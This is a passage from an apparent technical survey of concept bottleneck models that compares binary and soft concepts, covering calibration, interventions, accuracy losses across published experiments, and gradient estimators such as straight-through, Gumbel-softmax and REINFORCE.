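A marginalised prediction depends on the concept probabilities as well as the binary concept values. In the red-belly example, it equals 0.05 + 0.9p, where p is the concept probability, so it changes whenever p changes. This can make the model look like a soft one.

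The label predictor outputs a fixed 0.05 for birds without a red belly and 0.95 for birds with one, and p only sets how much each output counts. Raising p from 0.60 to 0.64 therefore shifts the result by 0.036. Because the predictor never receives p itself, a large weight cannot amplify this change as it can in a soft model.

Independent training makes this protection effective because the two fixed numbers then come from true concepts. In the cat and dog example, an independently trained label predictor was trained only on (1, 1), so its best output is 0.5. Sampling will sometimes produce "fur, no tail", a combination absent from the training data, so the output for it is an extrapolation. That output may happen to favour one animal, but training did not connect this preference to the small differences between the concept probabilities for cats and dogs.

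Joint training removes this guarantee, because samples such as "fur, no tail" are then part of what the label predictor learns from.

### Thresholds and calibration for rare concepts

If the probabilities are calibrated, a cut-off of 0.5 minimises the number of wrong concept values, but the model may never predict a rare concept. Suppose an eye ring appears in 2% of photographs and its predicted probability never exceeds 0.3. Of 100 photographs with a probability of 0.3, about 30 show an eye ring. Thresholding at 0.5 marks it absent in all 100, which is correct for about 70, but the label predictor never receives it as present. Marginalising marks it present in about 30% of the samples.

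Another option is to lower the threshold. If missing a concept does k times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold that minimises expected harm is 1 / (1 + k), or 0.2 when k is 4. In the eye-ring example, a threshold of 0.2 would detect all 30 eye rings but also produce 70 false alarms. Whether the misses or the false alarms are worse depends on the task. For example, missing severe hypotension distorts the early warning score more than missing a mild fever.

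Marginalising needs no threshold but depends on calibration. If the concept predictor outputs 0.9 for bellies that are red only 60% of the time, the marginalised prediction is 0.86 instead of 0.59. The thresholded prediction is 0.95 either way. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, which can correct such overconfidence without moving any probability across 0.5. It therefore improves marginalised predictions and doesn't change thresholded ones. Platt scaling also adds an offset to the logits, so it can change thresholded values too.

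Passing on binary values does not itself change how well calibrated the concept probabilities are. Park measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. On the bird data it was 2.38% for the soft model and 2.42% for the hard one, and on CIFAR-100 it was 4.16% for both. These averages are a poor guide to calibration on rare concepts, because a rare concept's score comes mostly from the many photographs that plainly lack it.

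### Two concepts that exclude each other

Suppose a bird's back is either solid or striped, and the concept predictor gives these two concepts probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. As a description of one uncertain choice, the numbers are sensible. Most concept bottleneck models, however, treat concepts as independent given the image, and sample each one separately:

| Solid | Striped | Share of samples |
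|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 36% |
| 0 | 1 | 16% |
| 1 | 1 | 24% |
| 0 | 0 | 24% |

In 48% of samples, the back is both solid and striped, or neither. If the concept list had five such pairs, all equally uncertain, 96% of samples would contain at least one impossible pair. Discarding the impossible samples leaves solid and striped backs in a ratio of 69 to 31, which doesn't match the original probabilities.

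A label predictor trained on true concepts has never received an impossible pair, so almost half of the average comes from predictions on inputs unlike any in its training data. Suppose it gives a solid-backed species a probability of 0.95 for a solid back, 0.05 for a striped one and, by accident, 0.9 for each impossible pair. The averaged prediction is then 0.78, although the correct value is 0.59. A soft model trained on predicted probabilities can avoid this error because it receives inputs like (0.6, 0.4) during training and can learn which label usually goes with them. Havasi and colleagues give this as one reason why hard models lose accuracy.

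Thresholding yields a possible pair here, (1, 0), but it fails when no option reaches 0.5. Three colours at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 all become 0, so the bird has no colour. Separate classifiers can also make the opposite error and predict several exclusive options at once. Almudévar and colleagues trained a standard concept bottleneck model on four classes of unequal frequency arranged in a spiral, with one yes/no concept per class. The model often gave several classes a probability near 1 for the same point, and it overpredicted the most common class.

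If the builder knows which concepts exclude one another, the fix is simple. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* applies a softmax to each such group so that its probabilities add up to 1, then sets the most probable concept to 1 and the others to 0. A sampled model could draw one concept per group instead, so it would predict solid 60% of the time and striped 40% of the time, but never both or neither. Looser dependencies, such as a black crown usually accompanying a black throat, require a model of the joint distribution, for example an autoregressive concept predictor (see "Predicting concepts one after another").

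### How a correction enters the model

A person who intervenes on a concept gives a yes or no, which the model has to convert into the kind of value its label predictor expects.

Correcting a hard concept requires no conversion, because the true value replaces the predicted one. A model that samples concepts uses the true value in every sample. Confirming the red belly raises the label probability from 0.59 to 0.95 in the marginalising model, but changes nothing in the thresholding model, which had already set the concept to 1.

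With probabilities, the person's answer replaces the predicted value with 0 or 1. This is just as simple to enter, but a label predictor trained on predicted probabilities may rarely have received such extreme values. In the cat and dog example, with its weight of 100 on fur minus tail, a dog's values of 0.88 and 0.92 give a label logit of −4, which correctly means "dog". If a person confirms that the dog has fur, the first value becomes 1 and the label logit rises to +8, so the model predicts "cat" with 99.97% probability. Confirming the tail as well brings the logit to 0, and the model can no longer tell the animals apart. Both corrections were accurate, but they removed the small difference between the two values that identified the animal.

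Logits are also difficult to correct, because no finite logit corresponds to certainty. Koh and colleagues replaced each concept's logit with the 95th percentile of its training-set logits for "present" and the 5th for "absent". Vandenhirtz and colleagues point out that the prediction may already be more extreme than the percentile. If the model gives yellow a logit of 6 and the 95th percentile is 4, confirming that the bird is yellow lowers the logit to 4 and weakens the evidence for a yellow warbler.

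Percentiles are even riskier for rare concepts. If a concept is present in 2% of training images and the concept predictor ranks every image correctly, the 95th percentile belongs to an image without the concept. Its logit may well be negative, and setting the concept to "present" would then insert a value that means "absent". The bird experiments come close to this problem, because the rarest attributes that Koh and colleagues kept occur in ten of 200 species, or about 5% of the photographs.

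Almudévar and colleagues also object that setting a concept's logit to a fixed percentile ignores the distribution of plausible logits. Even when a concept is known to be present, its logit could take many values, and by Bayes' rule the probability of each depends on how common that value is.

Koh and colleagues found that interventions on their joint bird model worked better when the label predictor received concept probabilities instead of logits. They suspected this was partly because intervening on a logit meant setting it to an arbitrary percentile.

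Whether concepts are thresholded, sampled or soft, correcting one leaves the others unchanged if the model treats them as independent. A person who changes the back pattern from striped to solid must set "solid back" to 1 and "striped back" to 0, or the two concepts will contradict each other. Koh and colleagues therefore corrected whole groups of related concepts at once, assuming that someone who looks at the back can report its pattern in a single answer.

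They also corrected only the attributes visible in the photograph. Shin and colleagues instead set invisible attributes to 0, using only bird photographs for which the model had every concept right. Interventions should have changed nothing, but the error rose to more than seven times its starting value. A black tern's wing is still black when a branch hides it, so 0 is the wrong value. A thresholded concept has no value for "unknown", but a model that uses probabilities or samples can keep its own estimate for a hidden attribute, and it could accept 0.7 from a person who is fairly sure.

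### Which models improve when people correct them

Havasi and colleagues also corrected concepts group by group, with one group per vital sign in the early warning task, and measured label accuracy after each step.

| Model | Label accuracy before corrections (early warning / birds) | As corrections accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 45.9% / 72.8% | Improves |
| Soft, sequential | 47.6% / 73.9% | Deteriorates |
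| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 48.0% / 75.4% | Deteriorates |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 48.0% / 82.7% | Deteriorates |
| Hard | 46.6% / 79.5% | Improves |

The sequential and joint models still mispredicted labels after every concept was set to its true value, even though the true concepts determine the label in both tasks. The example of the corrected dog above shows how this can happen.

The soft independent model passes on continuous values but responds to corrections like the hard model. Its label predictor was trained on true concepts, so it never learned to rely on small differences between probabilities, and a correction replaces a value it did not see in training, such as 0.6, with a 0 or 1, which it did. Once a person has corrected every concept, the hard model has nothing left to sample, and both label predictors receive the same input. Both were also trained on the same pairs of true concepts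 and labels, so any remaining difference must come from their design or fitting. A model's response to corrections therefore depends heavily on what its label predictor was trained on, and not only on whether its concepts are binary.

The gap between the soft and hard models before any correction is harder to interpret. It is under one point on the early warning task, where both use the same kind of label predictor. It is nearly seven points on birds, but there the soft model has a linear label predictor and trained for 60 epochs, while the hard model has a two-layer network and trained for 150.

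Koh and colleagues obtained a milder result on the same birds. Their sequential model, which passes logits, improved with corrections, but less than the independent one. They also trained models to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from ten concepts. The independent model started with a slightly larger error than the sequential and joint ones (0.435 against 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3), but had the smallest error once all ten concepts were correct. Corrections slightly increased the error of a joint model with a very low concept-loss weight. Interventions can therefore fail after sequential or joint training, but some leaky models stay correctable (see "When the concepts do not determine the label").

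Shin and colleagues tested the form of the concepts separately from training by giving the same trained models probabilities, thresholded values or an average over five samples at prediction time. Probabilities gave the lowest error before any corrections, and the gap narrowed as people corrected concepts. The same pattern appeared under independent training, where the label predictor could not have learned to use leaked information. In that case, the initial advantage of probabilities more plausibly comes from uncertainty about the concepts, which thresholding discards and five samples capture only roughly.

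The gap closed faster when the corrections began with the most uncertain concepts, those with probabilities closest to 0.5, for which thresholding also loses the most information. On birds, halving the error took 12 corrections in this order and 43 in random order. A hard model can use this order too if it keeps its concept probabilities for choosing corrections, even though its label predictor never receives them.

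## How much accuracy binary concepts cost

Binary concepts usually reduce label accuracy only slightly when the named concepts determine the label, but can reduce it greatly when they don't. When soft and hard models are otherwise alike, the drop on standard benchmarks is usually below 1.5 percentage points. It exceeds 5 points on bird photographs when every photograph has its own concept annotations, and 70 points on the synthetic images of shapes discussed earlier, whose concept lists omit facts the label depends on.

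### Soft and hard models with the same encoder

In November 2026, Park compared soft and hard models that shared an encoder, the network that turns an image into features. The encoder was a ResNet-18 for birds and a small two-layer network for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Park trained both models jointly. The soft model passed on probabilities, and the hard one averaged its predictions over binary samples.

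| Dataset | Soft | Hard | Loss (points) | Standard deviation over runs (soft / hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 67.5% | 67.3% | 0.3 | 0.45 / 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | 69.6% | 68.8% | 0.8 | 0.26 / 0.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.3% | 38.0% | 1.3 | 0.20 / 0.48 |
| Synthetic data | 58.3% | 58.8% | −0.5 | 6.91 / 5.63 |

Each accuracy is an average over ten runs, or five for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the loss is more than five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On birds, the loss is about one standard error, which is indistinguishable from no loss. For the synthetic data, Park generated a new dataset for every run, which would make the results vary too much to detect a one-point difference in either direction.

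For the table, Park tuned each model separately and kept the settings with the highest label accuracy on validation data. The search tried concept-loss weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, while Koh and colleagues used 0.01 for birds. A smaller weight gives the label loss more freedom to shape the concepts, so the table may understate how much accuracy a leakier soft model could gain.

The losses stay small when concept labels are scarce. Park deleted 30%, 50% or 70% of the training concept labels at random and found the hard model 0.1 to 0.2 points ahead on birds and 0.4 to 1.0 points behind on the two CIFAR datasets. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports losses of similar size, with the hard variant trailing the soft one by 0.3 and 1.1 points on two versions of a clothing dataset.

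The choice of encoder affects accuracy far more than the choice between hard and soft concepts. With a frozen CLIP encoder, Park's hard model reached 62.0% on CIFAR-100, 24 points higher than with the small network.

### Rounding the scores of a trained model

Soft and hard models trained separately can differ in more than how they represent concepts. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, avoided this by training one model, freezing it, and fitting two linear classifiers to predict the species from the model's 112 concept scores. One classifier received the continuous scores, and the other received the same scores rounded to 0 or 1.

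They did this for a standard jointly trained model and for a concept embedding model, which also computes a vector for each concept. They trained each model once on the usual species-level concept labels and once on the original annotations of each photograph.

| Model | Concept labels | Continuous scores | Rounded scores | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Species-level | 69.03% | 68.45% | 0.6 |
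| Concept embedding | Species-level | 69.68% | 69.54% | 0.1 |
| Standard | Per photograph | 57.16% | 52.06% | 5.1 |
| Concept embedding | Per photograph | 52.21% | 38.76% | 13.5 |

When concepts are labeled by species, every photograph of a species has the same pattern of labels. That pattern identifies the species, and rounding the concept scores to 0 or 1 preserves it. Labels assigned to each photograph separately vary within a species, so more of the information about the species lies in how high or low each score is, which rounding discards. The two kinds of label agree on only about 82% of photograph–concept pairs.

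The 13.5 points measure only how much information about the species the scores lose when they are rounded. A user who made a concept embedding model hard would not necessarily lose the same amount of accuracy, because the model's own label predictor uses the vectors as well as the scores, and reaches 67.5% with per-photograph labels.

Even the rounded scores contain more information about the species than the annotations do. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the true per-photograph concepts, and the best one identified 37.5% of the birds. With the standard model's rounded predictions, a classifier identified 52.1%. Part of this gain may be legitimate, because a network trained on many photographs can smooth out the errors of a single crowdworker. But the classifier was fitted to the model's own outputs, so it could also use mistakes that differ between species to tell them apart.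 A hard model with independent training could not learn from those mistakes and could lose more than 5 points of accuracy.

Rounding can also improve accuracy. In one variant, each concept score depended on a patch of only 33 by 33 pixels, and rounding the scores raised species accuracy from 42.8% to 46.0%. A linear classifier can't apply a threshold itself, so rounding gives it a nonlinear step.

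### Paying with more concepts

In *AnyBottle*, one disadvantage of binary values is that the bottleneck needs more concepts. The method starts with 8,192 candidate features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from a frozen image network. It adds them to the bottleneck one at a time, normally until the bottleneck roughly matches a black-box "teacher" on validation data or further concepts no longer help. The accuracy columns below show the difference from the teacher in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

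| Dataset | Concepts: binary / continuous | Accuracy against teacher: binary / continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (10 easy classes) | 90 / 34 | +0.1 / +0.3 |
| Dogs-10 (dog breeds) | 89 / 37 | +0.3 / −1.8 |
| Machines-15 | 141 / 110 | −0.9 / +0.3 |
| Mixed-20 (animals and machines) | 79 / 76 | −1.2 / −0.3 |
| Flowers-102 | 335 / 166 | +0.7 / +1.1 |
| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 465 / 447 | −4.6 / −2.2 |

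The continuous bottlenecks need fewer concepts on every dataset. The difference is within the spread over runs on Machines-15, Mixed-20 and ISIC-7, but on the other three datasets the binary bottlenecks need between 2 and 2.7 times as many. This makes more work for a reviewer who has to read the concepts, even if accuracy hardly changes. Averaged over the six datasets, the binary bottlenecks' accuracy is 0.9 points below the teacher's, and the continuous ones' is 0.4 points below.

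On Dogs-10, the binary bottleneck is 2.1 points more accurate than the continuous one, a difference of about ten of the 500 test photographs. This seems to be an effect of the stopping rule. The method stopped adding concepts to the continuous bottleneck at 37, when the bottleneck matched the teacher on the validation photographs, but on the test photographs it was 1.8 points less accurate than the teacher.

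The features also have no names until the selection is over, and no human annotations define when a feature is present. The comparison therefore shows how much accuracy drops when discovered features are made binary. The drop may be different for concepts that people chose in advance. *AnyBottle* includes two text datasets but compares binary and continuous concepts only on images, so the size of the drop in text models remains an open question.

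### An older comparison with uneven training

Most later papers take their picture of the trade-off from Havasi and colleagues, who reported label accuracy together with all-concepts accuracy:

| Model | Early warning: label / all concepts | Birds: label / all concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 45.9% / 38.7% | 72.8% / 48.1% |
| Soft, sequential | 47.6% / 38.7% | 73.9% / 46.1% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 48.0% / 38.7% | 75.4% / 47.7% |
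| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 48.0% / 35.6% | 82.7% / 47.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 47.9% / 32.1% | 82.1% / 0.1% |
| Hard | 46.6% / 38.7% | 79.5% / 68.0% |

On birds, the hard model is 4.1 points more accurate than the joint model with λ = 1 and 3.2 points less accurate than the one with λ = 0.1. Whether binary concepts reduce accuracy therefore depends on the loss weight, λ. The soft model with λ = 0.01 identifies 82.1% of the birds but gets every concept right in only one photograph in a thousand.

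The bird comparison has a further problem. The soft independent model and the hard model train their concept predictors on the same objective, without involving the label predictor, so their all-concepts accuracy should be about equal, as it is on the early warning task. On birds, however, it is 48.1% for the soft model and 68.0% for the hard one. The hard model's longer training can explain this gap, but the use of binary rather than soft concepts can't.

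The other difference is that the hard bird model has a two-layer label predictor, while the soft models have a linear one. The extra layer would give no advantage if all the concepts were correct, because a linear predictor can already pick the species whose pattern of concepts is closest. It can help only when some concepts are wrong, which is the case in a third of the photographs. Both differences probably favour the hard model, so a fair comparison might show that binary concepts lose more accuracy.

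The early warning task gives a cleaner comparison because all the models in the table have the same kind of label predictor and train for 20 epochs. The hard model is 0.7 points better than the soft independent model, which differs only in feeding the probabilities straight into the label predictor instead of averaging over samples. The hard model is 1.0 point worse than the sequential model and up to 1.4 points worse than the joint ones. So soft values help here only when the label predictor has trained on them.

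### Why bird accuracies differ between papers

Comparing accuracies from different papers gives little evidence of how binary concepts affect accuracy, because the same model can score very differently from one paper to another. On the same bird dataset, the concept embedding model reaches 69.6% in Park's experiments, 76.9% in those of Saralajew and colleagues and 81.8% in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026). This spread is as large as the 12-point gap between the 79.5% that Havasi and colleagues report for a hard model and the 67.5% that Park reports for a soft one.

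Some of this difference comes from the image network, since Havasi and colleagues used Inception v3, which is larger than the ResNet-18 in Park's experiments. But Saralajew and colleagues also used a ResNet-18 and still scored 7 points higher than Park with the concept embedding model, so training matters too. Park held back a fifth of the official training set for validation, which left 4,796 training photographs, whereas Havasi and colleagues list 5,994.

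Details inside the concept predictor can affect accuracy just as much. With a ResNet-50, Saralajew and colleagues compared concept scores computed from one shared set of features with scores that each had their own features. A linear classifier on the scores identified 64.7% of the birds in the shared version and 72.1% in the separate version. This 7-point difference is more than ten times the 0.6 points that the standard model with species-level labels lost to rounding. Such details also change the effect of rounding. With species-level labels, rounding lowered accuracy by 4.1 points in the shared version but did not lower it in the separate version. Therefore, only comparisons within a paper, with the same encoder and training, are informative.

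### Three sources of the loss

Havasi and colleagues attribute the accuracy lost with hard concepts to an incomplete concept set and to predicting concepts independently, which produces impossible combinations such as a back that is both solid and striped. Soft models can compensate for both problems by leaking extra information through their concept values. Thresholding also lowers accuracy by discarding genuine uncertainty about the concepts.

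A small example shows how the last two differ. Suppose two equally common species differ in three concepts, each describing a different body part. Species A has all three and species B has none. The concept predictor judges each part on its own and gives probabilities of 0.95, 0.4 and 0.4 that the concepts are present. The first part clearly points to A, while the other two are blurred and lean slightly towards B.

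| Method | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Threshold, then choose the species that matches most concepts | B |
| Sample each concept separately, choose the same way, and average | A, with 62% |
| Use the fact that the three concepts occur together | A, with 89% |

Thresholding gives (1, 0, 0), which is closer to B, because two weak pieces of evidence outweigh one strong piece. Sampling recovers the right species, but 83% of the samples mix the two species' concepts in a way no real bird does, which pulls the prediction towards 50%. The last row multiplies the odds from the three parts, 19 × ⅔ × ⅔ = 8.4 to 1 in favour of A. A soft model that passes logits can learn to do this by adding them, but a hard model can do it only if its concept predictor accounts for the connection between the concepts.

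Networks trained on bird images tend to recognise the species as a whole rather than each part separately, which probably explains why the accuracy losses on this dataset are often so small.

The comparisons differ in which cause they can isolate:

- **Lost uncertainty.** The rounding experiment with species-level labels comes closest. The concepts determine the species, and both classifiers learn from the model's outputs which concepts go together, so neither of the other causes should matter much. The loss was 0.6 points or less for the standard and concept embedding models, but 4.1 points for the ResNet-50 version with shared features, whose concept predictions were much less accurate.
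- **Independent prediction.** The early warning task has a complete concept set, and the hard model averages over samples. If its concept probabilities were right, including how they depend on one another, no other model could do better. Its loss of up to 1.4 points therefore points to the concept predictor. In line with this, an autoregressive concept predictor raised the hard model to 48.5%, slightly above every soft model.
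- **Incomplete concepts.** Havasi and colleagues isolated this cause by removing concepts while keeping the autoregressive predictor in the hard model. A large gap between soft and hard models then opened up, which the section "When the concepts do not determine the label" describes.

Park's accuracy losses on CIFAR have more than one cause. With every concept revealed, a hard model still reached only 75.1% on CIFAR-100, so the concepts don't fully determine the class, at least for a linear label predictor. Treating concepts as independent also lowers accuracy, since adding dependence between the binary concepts in Park's own model raised it by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.3 on CIFAR-100. Both gains are larger than the gap between the soft and hard models.

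Per-photograph bird labels don't determine the species, and they are also noisier, which should push more probabilities towards 0.5, where rounding discards the most information. The 5.1-point loss can't be divided between these two causes. Whether the bird data are complete therefore depends on which labels are used. Havasi and colleagues call the data complete and Saralajew and colleagues call them incomplete, and each description is correct for the labels it refers to.

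*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* uses decision trees that can show a model builder for which group of inputs the binary concepts are missing information.

### Concepts scored by vision-language models

The soft baseline can be misleading when a model such as CLIP scores the concepts. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that many of these models compute concept scores as a linear function of the image features, W_c f(x), and label scores as a linear function of those, W_f W_c f(x). The two matrices multiply into one, so with enough concepts the model is an ordinary linear classifier, and its predictions need not depend on what the concepts mean. Such models exceeded 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, a set of 100 image classes, even when the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law.

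A hard version of such a model may well be less accurate, but the lost accuracy would mostly be accuracy that had nothing to do with the concepts. Tapli and colleagues prevent the collapse by adding a nonlinear layer to the concept predictor. Thresholding the scores would also prevent it, but wouldn't make random strings meaningful. A hundred arbitrary binary values can still predict a label fairly well, as the experiment with random hyperplanes showed.

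Park's comparison between a hard model and the label-free model is also poor evidence that continuous values convey concepts better, because the label-free model kept its accuracy when Park shuffled the concept labels. With complete concept labels, the two models were equally accurate on CIFAR-10, and the hard model was 2.8 points behind on CIFAR-100. When only a tenth of the training images had concept labels, the hard model was 9 points behind on CIFAR-100 (53.7% against 62.7%).

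CLIP's scores are hard to threshold because they often don't reflect whether a concept is visible. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports an average score on bird photographs of 15.58 when the concept was present and 15.61 when it was absent from a bird of the same class. CLIP scored the images without the concept higher in 50% of cases on birds and 40% on ImageNet. No cut-off can make such scores a reliable guide to whether a concept is visible in a photograph. The resulting binary labels mostly describe the class, as the species-level bird labels do, so a hard model trained on them may also lose little accuracy.

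The position of the cut-off also affects how much a binary concept can convey about the class. A concept present in 1% of images can convey at most 0.08 bits, compared with a full bit for one present in half of them. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) reports that asking CLIP to choose between a description and its negation produces very unbalanced labels, and instead cuts each concept's scores at their median. Park's CIFAR labels come from Vandenhirtz and colleagues, who used the negation method, so the losses of 0.8 and 1.3 points might change with more balanced labels.

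## Training through a binary step

Independent training is the simplest way to train a hard model. The label predictor learns from the true concept values, which are already 0 or 1, so no gradient has to pass through the binary step.

The drawback of independent training is that the label predictor learns from true concepts but has to use predicted ones. If the concept predictor often misses striped backs, a label predictor trained on its outputs could learn to give that concept less weight, but one trained on true concepts weights it as if it were reliable. Vandenhirtz and colleagues attribute the weak points of an independently trained autoregressive model to this mismatch. On CIFAR-10 it classified 68.9% of images correctly, against 69.7% for their jointly trained hard model. On CIFAR-100, where the concept labels are noisy, its accuracy dipped when people began correcting concepts, but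 it matched or beat the jointly trained models once nearly all concepts were correct. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the autoregressive model also accounts for dependence between concepts, and on birds it was 1.5 points better than the hard model.

Sequential training removes the mismatch and still needs no gradient through the binary step, but errors in the predicted concepts can then leak label information if they differ between classes. *CB-SLICE* (2026), a method for finding groups of inputs on which a classifier fails, trains some of its models sequentially on thresholded concept predictions.

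Park combines joint and independent training by adding a third loss, −α · log p(y | c), which also trains the label predictor on the true concepts c. With α = 1, the hard model's label accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose only from 68.9% to 69.0%, but its average accuracy over the course of corrections rose from 81.9% to 82.9%.

### Why the label loss does not reach the concepts

In joint training, the gradient of the label loss L should travel back from the binary value b to the logit ℓ:

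∂L/∂ℓ = ∂L/∂b · ∂b/∂ℓ.

Thresholding makes the last factor, the derivative of b with respect to the logit, zero everywhere except at the threshold. For example, raising a logit from 1.5 to 1.6 leaves b at 1, so the label loss doesn't change. At the threshold, b jumps and the derivative is infinite.

The concept loss doesn't have this problem, because it uses the probability p before thresholding. Its derivative with respect to the logit is p − c. A joint model therefore still trains without a gradient estimator for the binary step. The concept predictor learns from the annotations alone, and the label predictor learns from the concept predictor's thresholded outputs, much as in sequential training. A gradient estimator is necessary only if the label loss is supposed to change the concepts.

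When the model samples b as 1 with probability p, the average loss is p · L(1) + (1 − p) · L(0). This average changes smoothly with p, so training can estimate its gradient, L(1) − L(0). With many concepts, training has to approximate the average, just as prediction does.

### Straight-through: pretending the step is smooth

Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, describe the straight-through estimator, which uses the binary value in the forward pass and copies its gradient to the logit in the backward pass:

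b = 1 if p ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0; ∂L/∂ℓ ≈ ∂L/∂b.

A common variant skips only the rounding in the backward pass and keeps the derivative of the sigmoid, which gives ∂L/∂ℓ ≈ ∂L/∂b · p(1 − p). The extra factor is 0.24 for p = 0.6 but only 0.01 for p = 0.99, so the label loss has little effect on concepts whose predicted probability is already near 0 or 1. This variant takes one line of code, which adds the difference between the rounded value and p to p, with gradients switched off for the difference.

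Both rules also work when b is sampled, and all of these variants are called straight-through estimators. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes the crude rule, which sets the derivative of the step to 1, from a version with a probabilistic basis. If random noise is added to the logit before thresholding, the probability that b = 1 is a smooth function of the logit, and for logistic noise that function is the sigmoid. Using the sigmoid's slope in the backward pass therefore approximates the true gradient of a noisy version of the network. The remaining error comes from replacing the difference in loss, L(1) − L(0), with the slope of L at a single point.

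### An example in which the concept moves the wrong way

Suppose the loss is (b − 0.45)², and b is 1 with probability p = 0.3. The loss is 0.3025 when b = 1 and 0.2025 when b = 0. The true gradient of the expected loss with respect to p is the difference, 0.10, so p should fall to 0.

Straight-through instead uses the slope 2(b − 0.45), which is 1.10 when b = 1 and −0.90 when b = 0. At p = 0.3, the average slope is 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.90 = −0.30, and in general it is 2(p − 0.45). Training therefore raises p until it settles at 0.45. This increases the expected loss from 0.2325 to 0.2475, although the lowest achievable value is 0.2025. If b is rounded from p instead of sampled, p rises to 0.5, where b becomes 1 and the slope turns positive, so p then oscillates around 0.5.

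Bengio and colleagues state that the estimator has the right sign when there is a single layer of binary units. This example has a single unit, but the estimator has the wrong sign because the loss is lowest at a value between 0 and 1 that b can never take.

A concept bottleneck with two labels and a logistic label predictor avoids this failure, because the predicted probability of the true label either only rises or only falls as b goes from 0 to 1. With many labels, it can rise and then fall. Suppose a yellow breast makes the true species more likely than a brown breast does, but favours another, brighter species even more. The true species might then be most probable at an imaginary "half-yellow" value, and the straight-through estimator could push the concept towards that value.

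Even when the estimated gradient has the right direction, its size can be far off. In the red-belly example, the label predictor gives a species 0.95 with a red belly and 0.05 without, so the correct gradient of the averaged prediction with respect to p is 0.90. But the estimate uses the slope of the logistic curve at its two ends, where the curve is nearly flat and the slope is only 0.28. For a label predictor that returns 0.993 and 0.007, the slope is 0.07 and the correct gradient is 0.99. The label loss then influences the concepts much less than expected from its weight, so the same λ can balance the label and concept losses differently in a soft and a hard model.

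### Gumbel-softmax and its temperature

A second approach replaces the binary sample with a smooth one. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, draw random noise first and then compute the sample as a differentiable function of the noise and the model's scores. Maddison and colleagues found the same distribution independently and named it the concrete distribution. For one yes/no concept it reduces to

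s = σ((ℓ + ln u − ln(1 − u)) / τ),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1 and τ is the temperature. The value s exceeds 0.5 with probability σ(ℓ) at any temperature, so rounding it gives an ordinary sample of the concept. As τ approaches 0, s itself approaches 0 or 1.

For a group of concepts that exclude each other, such as solid, striped and multi-coloured backs, the general form gives option i the value

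yᵢ = exp((ln πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((ln πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ), with gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ),

where πᵢ is the option's probability. Setting the largest value to 1 and the others to 0 draws exactly one option.

The plain version passes s, a soft concept, to the label predictor, which can learn to use values between 0 and 1. The straight-through version passes the rounded value, so the label predictor receives only zeros and ones, while the backward pass uses the gradient of s. As *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (2017) points out, the temperature in this version changes only the gradients and has no effect on the forward pass.

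Two draws for a concept with probability 0.6 show what the temperature does. Both round to 1.

| Noise u | τ = 1: value / slope | τ = 0.5: value / slope | τ = 0.1: value / slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.78 / 0.17 | 0.92 / 0.14 | 1.00 / 0.00004 |
| 0.42 | 0.52 / 0.25 | 0.54 / 0.50 | 0.70 / 2.1 |

At τ = 0.1 the values are closer to binary, but the slopes differ by a factor of more than 50,000. About four in five draws have a slope below 0.1, and the rest carry nearly all the gradient. A low temperature reduces bias but increases variance. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) and *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) both describe this trade-off. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it during training, to 0.5 in one experiment.

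"Low bias" does not mean none. *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020) notes that the plain version gives an unbiased gradient for the smoothed loss, which is a different loss from that of the binary model. The straight-through version can also still get the sign wrong. For the loss (b − 0.45)² with p = 0.3, the average gradients with respect to the logit are:

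| Estimator | Average gradient |
|---|---|
| Exact value | +0.021 |
| Straight-through with sampling | −0.063 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax, τ = 1 | −0.032 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax, τ = 0.5 | −0.022 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax, τ = 0.1 | +0.009 |

At low temperatures, most of the gradient comes from draws near the boundary, about half of which round to 0 and half to 1. The slopes −0.90 and 1.10 then get almost equal weight, and their mean is 0.10, the correct gradient in p. Averaging works here because the loss is quadratic. It would not correct the flat slopes in the red-belly example, which are 0.28 at both ends.

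### REINFORCE: correct on average, but noisy

The score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE, doesn't differentiate the loss at all. It multiplies the loss by a term that says how the sampled value depends on the logit:

∂L/∂ℓ ≈ (b − p) · L(b).

Bengio and colleagues prove that the estimator's average equals the true gradient. In the example, the estimate for p is 0.3025/0.3 = 1.01 when b = 1 and −0.2025/0.7 = −0.29 when b = 0. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to the true gradient of 0.10. However, 70% of single draws have the wrong sign, and the standard deviation is 0.59, about six times the gradient.

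Subtracting a baseline from the loss leaves the average estimate unchanged and can remove most of its noise. With the expected loss of 0.2325 as the baseline, the two estimates become 0.23 and 0.04. Both now have the right sign, and the standard deviation falls to 0.09.

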